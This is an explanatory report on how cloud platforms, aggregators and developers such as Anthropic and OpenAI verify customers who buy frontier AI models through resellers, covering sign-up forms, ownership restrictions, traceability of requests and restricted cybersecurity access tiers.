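# Who verifies the customer when cloud platforms and aggregators resell frontier AI models

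## How do frontier models reach customers through other companies?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. Hardly anyone who uses one holds a copy. The model runs on servers in a data centre, and other programs reach it over the internet through an application programming interface (API). They send it text (the prompt) and get text back (the output). The model developer, the company that trained the model, can sell API access directly, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do. These three also sell through other companies. By Anthropic's own count, more than 100,000 customers have used its Claude models through Amazon's cloud, according to TechRepublic's *AWS to Resell OpenAI Products After Microsoft Loses Exclusive License*.

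Some of the companies that resell frontier models are cloud platforms, which offer several developers' models under their own accounts and billing. The main ones are Amazon Bedrock, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS); Microsoft Foundry, on the Azure cloud; and Google's Vertex AI, now part of its Agent Platform. Others are aggregators, such as OpenRouter, which give access to many developers' models through one account and usually just forward the requests. The customer is whoever holds the account used to call the model. Many customers build products on the model for end users, who may not know which model they are using.

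Customer verification means checking who a customer is, who owns it and what it will use the model for. Banks call it "know your customer". Sellers do it partly because the law or company policy bars some customers. Anthropic's terms for Bedrock, for example, forbid giving access to people and countries under US sanctions, and allow use only in regions that Anthropic supports. To enforce rules like these, a seller needs to know where the customer is and which person or company ultimately owns or controls it (its beneficial owner).

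Verification can also give customers access to a less restricted model. When AWS announced Claude Fable 5, it said an older model would answer harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and health in its place. The same model without those limits, Claude Mythos 5, would go only to a small group of vetted customers. To decide who qualifies, a seller has to know what the customer does and whether its stated purpose is genuine.

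When misuse is discovered afterwards, an investigator wants to connect the harmful request to a real person or company. The AWS customer agreement, updated on 1 June 2026, requires a valid email address and form of payment for an account. These may help the investigator, but they reveal little about ownership or purpose.

A developer that sells directly signs the contract, runs the model, sends the bill and can see the traffic. When it sells through another company, those jobs are divided between them. The seller of record is the company that legally sells the model to the customer, even if another company sends the bill. The inference operator, which may be a different company, runs the model when a request arrives ("inference" means running a trained model).

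### The platform runs the model

Claude in Amazon Bedrock is the clearest example of a frontier model reaching customers through another company. The customer opens an AWS account and gets access to a Claude model under criteria that Bedrock sets for each model. The customer's program signs each request with AWS credentials. AWS checks the signature, runs the model on its own servers, returns the answer and adds the charge to the customer's AWS bill.

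Anthropic supplies Claude through Amazon Bedrock, but its staff have no access to the servers that run it, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*. AWS keeps each model developer's models in a separate deployment account that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Anthropic still has some say over the heaviest users, because customers need its approval to raise their quotas above 5 million input tokens a minute (a token is a fragment of a word).

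AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, as it stood in June 2026, names Anthropic, not AWS, as the seller of Claude on Bedrock. Anyone who uses the model there agrees to Anthropic's commercial terms, which require customers to cooperate when Anthropic asks them to verify their identity and use. Under the service terms that AWS published on 11 May 2026, AWS invoices customers for models that third parties sell.

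This arrangement is a bit odd for verification because Anthropic has the contractual right to ask customers who they are but cannot see what they do. AWS, which is not the seller, runs every request and holds the account. Anthropic's terms also let it suspend a customer, but it would presumably need AWS to carry out the suspension because the login belongs to AWS.

A model's developer is not always its seller on Bedrock, where OpenAI sells some of its models and AWS sells others. Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's proprietary models, which it does not release for download, arrived on 28 April 2026, one day after OpenAI and Microsoft revised a partnership that had required developers to use Azure for most OpenAI services. In November 2026, AWS's listing for a later proprietary model, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra (Amazon Bedrock Edition)*,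 named OpenAI as the seller, with payment through the AWS bill. But in June 2026, AWS named itself as the seller of gpt-oss, a family of OpenAI models whose weights anyone can download. It did the same for models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, while Cohere, AI21 Labs and Stability AI sold their own.

Microsoft's sale of OpenAI models on Azure also belongs in this group. Since 2023 Microsoft has offered them as its own service, so it both sells the models and runs the inference. Google has offered Claude since 2024 under an arrangement like Bedrock's, running the model on its own servers and billing the customer itself.

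### The developer runs the model behind the platform's login

AWS customers can also buy Claude in a second way, which looks almost identical on the invoice. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a service in which AWS handles login and billing and Anthropic handles everything else.

Sign-up starts in the AWS console, where the customer accepts Anthropic's licence agreement and AWS's own terms. AWS creates a subscription in its marketplace, the online shop where other companies sell to AWS customers, and sends the customer to Anthropic's site. There the customer gives the email address of the organisation's owner and fills in a form with the organisation's name, entity type, country and intended use. Completing the form creates a new Anthropic account tied to the AWS account. Anthropic therefore receives information directly from the customer, but it is self-declared, and the published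 steps include no identity document. When the customer sends a request, AWS's gateway creates a signed identity token and forwards it to Anthropic, which runs the model and processes the prompt. AWS processes the billing and identity data.

The two AWS services differ in which company controls the software on the machines that run Claude, and therefore in which company can look at a prompt. Claude may run on Amazon's hardware in either service. Anthropic uses AWS infrastructure for Claude Platform on AWS, and might still run requests elsewhere only for workspaces that customers created before 18 September 2026.

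Microsoft Foundry works like the second AWS service rather than Bedrock. Customers log in through Azure and pay through the Azure Marketplace, and Anthropic operates the model under both hosting options, according to its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Under "Hosted on Azure", Anthropic runs the service on Microsoft's infrastructure and stores any content it retains there, including content its safety systems flag for Anthropic's review. Safety scores, identifiers and usage data go to Anthropic's systems outside Azure. Under "Hosted on Anthropic", the model runs on Anthropic's infrastructure. In late 2026, this was the only option for the Fable and Mythos models.

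Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* says that Anthropic operates the inference and is the data processor. Microsoft agrees, and adds that Anthropic also provides the service-level agreement, the promise about reliability. When customers first deploy Claude, they accept the marketplace terms and pick an industry from a list. They provide much less information than on the form for Claude Platform on AWS, although Microsoft already has whatever they supplied when they opened their Azure accounts.

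### Aggregators, and customers who bring their own key

An aggregator adds another company between the customer and the model. The customer opens an account with the aggregator and pays it. The aggregator has its own accounts with developers or cloud platforms, each with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to whoever runs the model. When the customer sends a request, the aggregator checks the customer's credentials, replaces them with its own key and forwards the request, so the developer or cloud platform sees a request from the aggregator.

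A developer's check on "the customer" may therefore cover only the aggregator and nobody behind it. An aggregator may also forward a request to a cloud platform instead of the developer, which puts two companies between the customer and the developer. Anthropic's terms for Bedrock let a customer build products for its own users but forbid it to resell the service without Anthropic's approval. The difference can be small in practice, because an app that passes a user's text straight to Claude does technically much the same thing as an aggregator.

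In a bring-your-own-key arrangement, the customer opens their own account with the developer, obtains a key and gives it to an intermediary, such as an aggregator or a coding tool. The intermediary forwards requests under that key. The developer bills the customer for the model, and the intermediary may charge a fee for its own service. Any check the developer made when it opened the account therefore applies to the account that sends the requests.

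Anyone who holds the key can act as the customer, and the customer has given it to someone else. For Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic suggests a short-term key when a separate process, such as a gateway, needs a credential. These keys last at most 12 hours, which limits how long a leaked key is useful. Until it expires, though, the developer cannot tell the customer from anyone else using the key.

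### Who sells, runs, bills and reads

The first two rows below are based on company documents from May to late 2026. Anthropic's guide to Foundry mentions a marketplace offer without naming the seller, so that entry is an inference. The last two rows follow from the route a request takes, and an individual company's contract may differ.

| Arrangement | Seller of record | Inference operator | Whose terms bind the customer | Who bills | Who can read prompts | Who can suspend |
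|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform runs the model (Amazon Bedrock) | Anthropic for Claude; OpenAI for GPT-5.6 Terra; AWS for gpt-oss | AWS | AWS's, plus the seller's or the model licence | AWS | AWS, for some models; not the developer | AWS; for Claude, also Anthropic by contract |
| Developer runs it behind the platform's login (Claude Platform on AWS; Claude in Microsoft Foundry) | Anthropic, through the platform's marketplace (inferred for Foundry) | Anthropic | Anthropic's and AWS's on AWS; marketplace terms on Foundry | AWS or Microsoft | Anthropic | Anthropic; the platform, by closing the cloud account |
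| Aggregator forwards the request | Usually the aggregator | The developer or a cloud platform | The aggregator's, which may pass on the developer's | The aggregator | The aggregator and the inference operator | The aggregator; the company upstream can cut off the aggregator |
| Customer brings its own developer key | The developer | The developer | The developer's and the intermediary's | The developer, plus any fee to the intermediary | The intermediary and the developer | Either one, for its own service |

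The column on reading prompts has changed most. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that in June 2026 AWS customers who wanted Fable 5 on Bedrock had to let Anthropic receive and review their prompts. By November AWS had ended that arrangement and did any human review itself, according to its *Data retention* page. For OpenAI's proprietary models, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS retains traffic that a classifier flags and does not share it with OpenAI.

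### One request, followed through

Suppose a small firm sells a web app that uses Claude in Amazon Bedrock to summarise contracts. A paralegal at another company uploads a lease and asks for a summary.

The firm is the customer, and it knows the most about the paralegal who sent the lease. It probably has their name, email address and network address, and perhaps a payment card. Its server puts the lease in a prompt with instructions, signs the request with the firm's AWS credentials and sends it.

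AWS now has the text of the lease, at least while it answers the request. It can also tie the request to the firm's account, to the identity within that account that signed it and, on one of Bedrock's two endpoints, to a project. Since May 2026 customers have been able to attach labels such as team or environment to requests on more of Bedrock's interfaces, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands support for request-level usage attribution* (2026) describes. The firm could put a user number in such a label, but the labels are optional and meant to help the firm analyse its own usage. AWS doesn't know who the paralegal is unless the firm adds an identifier such as a user number or her name appears in the lease.

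Anthropic learns even less. AWS's service terms allow it to share information about a customer's use of a model with the model's developer, but not the content. Some Anthropic products, such as its coding tool Claude Code, embed metadata in their requests, and a further clause allows AWS to tell Anthropic which of this metadata is present so that Anthropic can attribute usage to its products. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in company terms, preserved the clause's wording and dates it to 16 June 2026. Anthropic could learn from such a notice that a request came from Claude Code, but not who typed it.

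If the firm had built the same app on Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic would receive the lease, the firm's workspace number and the identity token from AWS, and could match them to the organisation name, country and intended use on the sign-up form. On Foundry, Anthropic would also process the lease, and each answer would carry request identifiers that help support staff trace the request in both Anthropic's and Azure's systems. Through an aggregator, the model developer would see the aggregator's key and could not tell the firm from the aggregator's other customers unless the aggregator chose to send something that distinguished it. If the aggregator used the firm's own key, the model developer would see the firm's account again, but the request would come from the aggregator's servers.

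On all of these routes, neither the developer nor the platform knows who the paralegal is. AWS's customer agreement makes the firm responsible for whatever its end users do. To find her, an Anthropic investigator who started from a harmful output would have to go through AWS to the firm, and then rely on the firm's own records. Anthropic recommends that customers on Bedrock and Foundry keep activity logs for at least 30 days. If the firm has kept none, the investigator can trace the output only as far as the firm.

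## Whose checks does an ordinary cloud customer pass?

The firm with the contract-summarising app had to open an account with a cloud platform before it could send a lease to Claude. The information the platform collected then is most of what anyone can later find out about the firm without asking it. For a model on general sale in 2026, a cloud platform usually confirmed that the customer could pay and collected a billing address and whatever the customer chose to write about itself. Developers that sell directly sometimes ask for a passport and a company registration number, but only from some customers.

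### The form on Amazon Bedrock

Until October 2025, AWS customers had to turn on each Bedrock model manually. AWS then turned the models on by default, as it announced in *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025). Anthropic's models still required a first-time-use form, a requirement that AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* describes as unique to Anthropic.

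The sample code in AWS's *Request access to models* shows a short form with fields for the company's name, website, industry and intended use of the model, with room for about 8,000 characters on the last. The customer also states whether the users will be inside the company, outside it or both. The form has no field for a registration number, a country, an owner or the name of the person filling it in. A student or lone developer without a company website can give a personal portfolio or a GitHub profile (a public page of someone's code) instead.

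AWS grants access as soon as the customer successfully submits the form. If anyone at AWS or Anthropic reads the answers, they do so afterward. AWS stores the answers, and its *GetUseCaseForModelAccess* documents a command that retrieves them, so an investigator could compare the customer's stated purpose with the actual use. In GovCloud, the separate part of AWS for US government work, the answers can lead to a refusal. The form could therefore be used to screen customers elsewhere too, if the companies wanted it to be.

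One form can also cover many accounts. Large customers often group their AWS accounts into an "organisation" under one management account. If the management account submits the form, the other accounts inherit the approval, and Anthropic's *Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* confirms that this happens automatically. Some AWS regions, which customers have to opt in to, need a new form. The answers on the form may therefore have little to do with what a particular account does. A software group could describe an internal writing assistant, and a subsidiary that joined later could run a public chatbot under the same approval.

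The bigger gap is that customers can skip the form altogether. Bedrock has two endpoints, the web addresses where customers' programs send requests. Customers need the form to call Claude through the older one, bedrock-runtime, but not through the newer one, bedrock-mantle. AWS recommends bedrock-mantle for new applications, and on 4 June 2026 it introduced a Bedrock console built around that endpoint, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches a redesigned console optimized for OpenAI- and Anthropic-compatible APIs* (2026). AWS's *Inference using Anthropic Messages API* gives customers of its separate European cloud the opposite advice, and Anthropic's Claude Code guide still directed Bedrock users to the form in autumn 2026. Even so, many new customers will probably never see it. It is hard to regard the form as a safeguard when customers who don't want to describe their purpose can use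 the other endpoint.

That leaves the checks on the AWS account itself, such as the requirement for a valid payment method. The first call to a third-party model starts a subscription in the background, which can take up to 15 minutes. Calls may succeed during that time, even if AWS later finds that a condition has not been met and blocks further calls.

AWS also screens accounts in ways that its guide to the form does not describe. In *Amazon Bedrock models access revoked all of a sudden*, a 2024 post on AWS's public help forum, a customer reported losing access to Claude after months of use. AWS support attributed the loss to the customer's Russian tax address. The customer had also lost access to Meta's Llama models but could still use Amazon's and Mistral's. In another 2024 thread, *Claude 3 Sonnet this offer is not available to accept*, an error message listed the customer's country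 as one possible reason for a refusal. These are individual reports, but they suggest that AWS used billing records it already held to apply each developer's country limits, even after granting access.

In *AWS India account not authorized when submitting Anthropic FTU form*, a 2026 post, a developer with a new personal account said that AWS had verified their identity and card, then rejected the form as unauthorised. The reason is unclear, but it may have been a general restriction on new accounts rather than a judgement about the developer. Either way, AWS seems to have based the decision on what it knew about the account, since the form never went through.

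### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft had stricter requirements for Claude. Around the middle of 2026, while Claude was in preview on Foundry, Microsoft limited it to subscriptions under an Enterprise Agreement or the enterprise version of the Microsoft Customer Agreement. Customers usually arrange these agreements through Microsoft's sales staff, so Microsoft normally knows which legal entity it is dealing with. Other subscriptions had a default quota of zero requests a minute.

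The billing account also had to be in a country where Anthropic sells the models. Microsoft excluded free trials, student subscriptions, sponsored accounts, start-ups that paid only with credits, and customers who bought Azure through a reseller under its Cloud Solution Provider programme. Most of these exclusions look commercial, since an account that runs on free credits can't pay a marketplace charge. But excluding resellers' customers also kept resellers out of the chain between Anthropic and the customer.

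In 2023, customers who wanted to use OpenAI's models on Azure had to register with details of their business and planned use, then wait for Microsoft's approval. By 2025 Microsoft had dropped this requirement for most models. It kept registration for some of the newest ones, and for customers who wanted weaker content filters or no human review of their prompts.

Google organises access by project, a container for a customer's cloud services that is linked to a billing account. In 2025 a customer who wanted Claude opened its page in Google's model catalogue, filled in a short form about the business and accepted Anthropic's terms. As on Bedrock, the customer supplied the business details itself. To use Google's own Gemini models, a customer needed only a project, billing and acceptance of Google's terms.

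### What the contract adds

Because Bedrock customers accept a contract with Anthropic by calling Claude for the first time, many may not have noticed it. The version AWS carried in mid-2026 was dated 18 August 2025.

Anthropic can ask for help verifying a customer only through reasonable requests that support compliance with its usage policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. It can therefore check customers later if it has a reason to. Since Anthropic can't see the traffic on Bedrock, that reason would have to come from AWS, usage figures or somebody outside. Anthropic would presumably also have to go through AWS to reach the customer, because the terms provide for notices to the address the customer gave Anthropic, and the first-time-use form has no field for one.

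The terms bar customers from reselling Claude without Anthropic's approval and from helping anyone else do so. The regional limits apply to the customer's users as well as the customer, so a company in a permitted country can break the terms by serving people in a barred one.

The customer is responsible for all activity under its account, including that of its end users. If a third party brings a claim against Anthropic because one of those users broke the usage policy, the customer must defend Anthropic and pay any judgment. The terms otherwise cap liability at the previous 12 months' fees, but the cap does not apply to these claims. The customer is also responsible to AWS for its end users. A careful company therefore has good reason to know who they are, but Anthropic's Bedrock terms do not require any identity check on them.

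Two Wall Street banks applied the licence terms to their own employees without any check by the seller. *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan removed Claude from the list of approved models for its Hong Kong staff in June 2026 because of the usage terms in its licence. Goldman Sachs had done the same in April. Large banks have compliance departments that read licence terms, but the customers that Anthropic most wants to exclude are unlikely to restrict themselves this way.

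### Buying from the developer instead

Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April 2026, as TechRadar reported in *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists three triggers: access to certain capabilities, routine platform integrity checks, and other safety or compliance measures. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reported that using Claude from an unsupported region or reselling access without permission can also lead to a check.

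An individual needs a physical, government-issued photo ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept scans or digital IDs. Someone verifying an organisation needs the same, plus the organisation's legal name, address and business registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the ID images, and Anthropic can view the records there when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

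This is much stronger evidence of identity than the Bedrock form. A registration number leads to an official record, and a passport with a matching selfie connects the request to an actual person. But Anthropic's list of required information does not include the organisation's owners.

OpenAI's checks go further into company records. Singh reported in the Business Standard that the organisation verification OpenAI introduced in April 2025 relied on a government ID, and that one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. By late 2026, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* covered both identity and business verification, and OpenAI could require either or both before a customer used certain products, features or models.

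For business verification, OpenAI asks for the organisation's legal name as officially recorded, its current address, and accurate information about its activities or intended use. It may also request a tax or registration number, official documents and proof that the person applying is authorised to do so. It may check the answers against business registers or tax records and carry out compliance or risk screening. It can refuse the application, and it does not allow staff to override a result manually. Each person can now complete identity verification for only one account or organisation.

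An ordinary direct customer may never go through these checks. Anthropic said it was introducing verification for a few use cases. OpenAI lets customers who fail verification, or never complete it, keep the access they already have. According to *What does phone verification look like?*, OpenAI requires a phone number for a customer's first API key. So a small company that buys a generally available model directly, and triggers no further checks, may have proved little more than it would have to AWS.

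A developer that sells directly controls the login and sees the requests, so it can show a verification prompt to a customer whose use looks odd. A Bedrock customer has no Anthropic account in which such a prompt could appear. OpenAI warns that approval for one product or access path does not necessarily activate another. AWS's guide to model access lists no form for OpenAI's models on Bedrock.

### Who owns the customer?

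Location used to be the main test of whether a company could use Claude. On 4 September 2025 Anthropic added an ownership test. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred organisations, wherever they operate, if their ownership puts them under the control of a place where Anthropic does not sell, such as China. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

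Anthropic said it adopted the policy because companies under Chinese control can face legal demands to share data or help the intelligence services, even when they operate through subsidiaries abroad. Its other reason was that these companies could use Claude's answers to train competing models, a technique called distillation. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, the policy was the first of its kind from a major US AI company and also applied to organisations that used Claude through cloud services.

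Indirect ownership can be hard to count. If a company in Shenzhen owns 60% of a company in Singapore, which owns 60% of one in Ireland, multiplying the shares gives the Shenzhen company 36% of the Irish one, below the threshold. But the Shenzhen company can probably still control the Irish one, because there is a majority owner at each step. Anthropic's announcement gives no method for counting indirect shares, although its broader wording about control seems to cover this case. Whoever applies the rule therefore needs to know the whole ownership chain, which a billing address doesn't show.

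Bedrock's terms apply the ownership rule to customers only by reference. The terms date from August 2025, 17 days before the rule, but they incorporate Anthropic's policy on supported regions, which now covers ownership. Microsoft's documentation gives Foundry customers a similar reference. Neither Bedrock's form nor Microsoft's published conditions for Claude included a question about owners in 2026. The published steps show the platforms applying the country rule, at least to billing details, but don't show any platform investigating who owns a customer.

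Ant Group and ByteDance, though barred from using Claude, reportedly reached it through overseas entities, cloud services and VPNs, which disguise a user's location (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*). *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (The News International, 2026), summarising the Financial Times, said that Ant had used Claude Code through workarounds. Anthropic responded by increasing its detection efforts. The reports don't establish which cloud was involved or what it had checked, so they can't show that a particular platform failed. But they are consistent with a system in which an overseas subsidiary with an acceptable address and a working payment card looks like any other customer.

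Anthropic's direct checks have been uneven too. Its updated policy took effect on 12 November 2026 and tests customers by location and company ownership. EconoTimes reported that some users lost their accounts after showing Chinese passports, while others passed and kept their accounts. One user said Anthropic approved them on 31 October, reviewed them again on 12 November and then closed the account. Nationality is not one of the policy's tests, so some of these decisions may have depended on other information, such as where the person logged in. Anthropic had not published the number of checks or closures by then.

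### When OpenAI left China and Azure stayed

A customer's access to a model can depend on which company sells it. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their API traffic from 9 July. Microsoft said nothing had changed for its Azure customers there, who could still use OpenAI's models hosted outside the country. As the seller, Microsoft applied its own rules on who could buy the models, and later that year it reportedly limited the service in China to business customers.

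OpenAI's own products were still unavailable in China in September 2025, as Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) noted. Since then, developers have more often remained the seller when a platform carries their models. Anthropic and OpenAI both do so on Bedrock, where OpenAI's regional rules presumably apply to the models it sells. A developer that is also the seller can write the rules, even if it depends on the platform to enforce them.

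### One start-up, several ways in

A hypothetical six-person start-up in Dublin wants to use Claude to answer insurance customers' questions. A holding company in Singapore owns 60% of the start-up, and a technology company in Shenzhen owns all of the holding company. Anthropic's rule bars the start-up from using Claude at all. The founders may not know this, and they honestly answer every question they are asked.

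If they buy directly and trigger no verification, Anthropic has their contact and payment details, and sees requests coming from Ireland. If Anthropic asks for business verification, they supply the company's genuine name, address and registration number, and a founder's passport. None of this mentions Shenzhen, but Irish companies file lists of their shareholders, so anyone who looked up the registration number could find the Singapore company and then look for its owner in Singapore's register.

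On Bedrock's older endpoint, the founders give AWS an email address, a card and an Irish tax address. They enter the company's name and website in the first-time-use form, add a sentence about insurance and get access straight away. On bedrock-mantle they skip the form. Claude Platform on AWS would collect a little more, because its sign-up form includes the organisation's type and country, but Ireland is accepted.

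Foundry would probably have turned the start-up away in mid-2026, because a company of this size is unlikely to have an enterprise agreement with Microsoft and may well be paying with start-up credits. Those are the wrong grounds for refusal, since a larger company with the same owner and an enterprise agreement would have met the published conditions.

The table shows what each seller or platform can establish through its published sign-up steps. The Google row describes 2025, and the others describe 2026. "Self-declared" means the customer supplies the answer and the published steps include no check of it. Companies may run other checks they do not publish.

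| Route | Payment | Legal identity | Beneficial owner | Location | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock, older endpoint | Valid payment method | Self-declared name and website | No published check | Billing and tax address | Self-declared |
| Claude on Bedrock, bedrock-mantle | Valid payment method | Whatever the AWS account holds | No published check | Billing and tax address | Not collected |
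| Claude Platform on AWS | AWS billing | Self-declared name and entity type | No published check | Self-declared country, plus AWS billing details | Self-declared |
| Claude on Foundry, in preview | Active billing on an enterprise subscription | Party to an enterprise contract with Microsoft | No published check | Billing country | Industry chosen from a list |
| Claude on Google's platform | Billing account | Self-declared business details | No published check | Billing address | Self-declared |
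| Anthropic directly, when it asks for business verification | Payment details | Legal name, registration number and a person's photo ID | Not on the list of required information | Organisation's address | Not on the list of required information |
| OpenAI directly, when it asks for business verification | Payment details | Official name, possibly checked against registers and documents | Not listed, though risk screening might find it | Registered or operating address | Activities or intended use |

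The beneficial-owner column has the fewest entries, even though ownership decides this start-up's case. To find the Shenzhen company, someone would need access to company registers and a reason to look.

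## Do restricted access tiers survive when a platform resells the model?

The start-up in Dublin wanted a model on general sale, but developers reserve some models and settings for customers who meet set conditions. These levels of access are called access tiers. Most of the tiers sold in 2026 were for cybersecurity, because a model that helps a company find flaws in its own software can also help an attacker exploit them.

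OpenAI and Anthropic both sell restricted access tiers through cloud platforms. The tiers mostly survived resale because the developer, sometimes with the US government, still decided who qualified. Where a platform couldn't meet a tier's conditions, Anthropic withheld the tier from most customers there. The published rules are weaker on what happens after a customer is approved.

### How a tier is enforced

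Someone first has to decide that an organisation is eligible. Someone then has to link the organisation to a particular account, because the servers that handle requests identify accounts, not companies. The account needs permission to use the restricted model or setting, and someone must be able to revoke it.

A developer that sells directly manages restricted access in its own records. Anthropic issues a "grant" to an organisation when it approves it, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*. An administrator at the customer attaches the grant to a workspace, a subdivision of the account with its own members. The ordinary safeguards still apply to requests from other workspaces. Anthropic's console checks each workspace's settings. If the customer adds more people than a capped tier allows, its assigned workspaces lose access until it removes some.

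Anthropic approves the organisation, but the cloud platform holds the account records, so Anthropic can't tell from an AWS account number whose account it is. It therefore asks the customer to prove control of the account. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as of early December 2026, the customer signs in to Anthropic's verification portal, enters the 12-digit AWS account number and creates a "role", a named set of permissions, in that account. Normally only an administrator can create a role, so its presence shows that the applicant controls the account. Google Cloud and Azure customers run similar commands. A customer can link up to ten AWS accounts or Google projects.

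### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers on Bedrock

OpenAI's procedure on AWS seems to rely more on staff than on software. On 11 August 2026, OpenAI brought two cybersecurity tiers to Bedrock (OpenAI, *Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026). Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards adjusted for authorised defensive work. Daybreak Red offers models OpenAI trained specifically for cybersecurity. Customers must enrol in Daybreak Access, OpenAI's vetting programme, before using either tier.

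AWS's *Daybreak Red* describes how customers get access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, the model in the Red tier, through a vetting programme it calls Trusted Access for Cyber. The customer contacts OpenAI to enrol, or asks its AWS account team about eligibility. After OpenAI approves it, the customer asks the account team for access on AWS. It can then call the model in one AWS region through the bedrock-mantle endpoint, using the model's own identifier. Ordinary Claude customers can skip the first-time-use form on the same endpoint, so a lax check on ordinary models doesn't prevent a strict one on a restricted model.

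AWS does not explain in its instructions how it learns that OpenAI has approved a company, or how it confirms that the approved company is the one that holds the AWS account. An account manager who knows the customer may be a good check on both, but this is harder for outsiders to assess than Anthropic's linking procedure.

AWS Marketplace's *OpenAI Daybreak Red* lists OpenAI as the seller of record, and subscribers accept OpenAI's licence. The listing says the model is intended for systems that the customer owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. AWS runs the model. Amazon (2026) says it designed both tiers so that nobody can access prompts or outputs, and that customers don't have to share data with OpenAI. OpenAI therefore chooses the customers but can't read their prompts.

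OpenAI had used Bedrock for a restricted release before. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked it to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI objected to making government approval the long-term default. Quartz reported that there were 20 partners and that Bedrock was one way for them to get access. AWS presumably opened the models only to the approved partners' accounts, which its staff could have done by hand for so few. OpenAI didn't name the partners, so outsiders can't tell how many used Bedrock. The restriction on Bedrock ended on 9 July, when all three models went on general sale there.

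### Who decides about Claude Mythos?

Mythos is Anthropic's most capable family of models for cybersecurity. Anthropic released the first, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which gave organisations responsible for critical software time to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Amazon Bedrock offered the model as part of the project from 7 April, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). By mid-2026, Anthropic was expanding Glasswing to about 200 partners, according to Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026).

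Mythos 5 followed in June. At first only customers who already had Mythos Preview could use it, according to AWS (2026).

Microsoft and Anthropic differed in their documentation on who decides which customers get access. Microsoft said in its June 2026 documentation for Foundry that Anthropic alone decided who got Mythos and that defensive cybersecurity work had priority. In November, Anthropic said in its guide to Bedrock that Amazon Bedrock sets the access criteria for each Claude model. Read alone, that sentence suggests AWS could admit anyone it liked.

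Later announcements suggest otherwise. The same guide lists Mythos 5 and 5.1 as requiring verification, which Anthropic carries out. When Mythos 5.2 reached GovCloud on 30 November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) told account owners to apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic网安模型进入美政府云，机构称已查出12.9万漏洞* (2026), said organisations must also meet other eligibility conditions. Most likely, Anthropic decides which organisations qualify, while AWS sets conditions for its own service and turns access on or off. Neither company describes a way for AWS to admit a customer that Anthropic has refused.

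Since 6 October 2026, one programme has covered these decisions. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced the merger of Glasswing with an older programme that had relaxed the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. The new programme has three tiers, and all of them include Mythos:

- Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Individuals can apply as well as organisations.
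- Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on an organisation's systems to test them. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users.
- Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 users in each organisation.

Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member of the Specialized tier. Existing Glasswing members move into that tier without new approval for current models. A government can therefore help decide who gets a model on Bedrock.

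Applicants have to prove far more than ordinary cloud customers do. An organisation goes through the same business verification as some of Anthropic's direct customers, and the higher tiers require further evidence. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must show that it registered at least a year ago and has at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It also needs public information about its services, plus a recent client reference, redacted contract or redacted test report. Anthropic asks for evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

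A Bedrock customer that has given AWS only a card and an address must therefore open an Anthropic account and pass the developer's checks before it can use a restricted tier. For these customers, at least, this closes much of the gap between buying from a platform and buying directly. The published list still doesn't include who owns the applicant. However, in October 2026 Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel access among the possible reasons for refusal, and investigating either could involve looking into the applicant's owners.

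### The Cyber Verification Program, cloud by cloud

In July 2026, Foundry customers could apply to the older programme, but customers of Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI could not, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. Even if Anthropic would have approved a security team on Bedrock or Vertex AI, the team had to buy Claude another way or put up with the blocks.

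By early December every major cloud was on Anthropic's list, but Anthropic limited the programme on Bedrock to organisations that already had an exemption from its data-retention rules. It did so because the programme requires by default that people can review warnings from automated safety systems, and Bedrock didn't yet support this. Anthropic planned to open applications to more Bedrock customers after releasing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that lets eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

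The table compares the two dates. We infer who runs the model on Claude Platform on Google Cloud from the AWS service of the same name.

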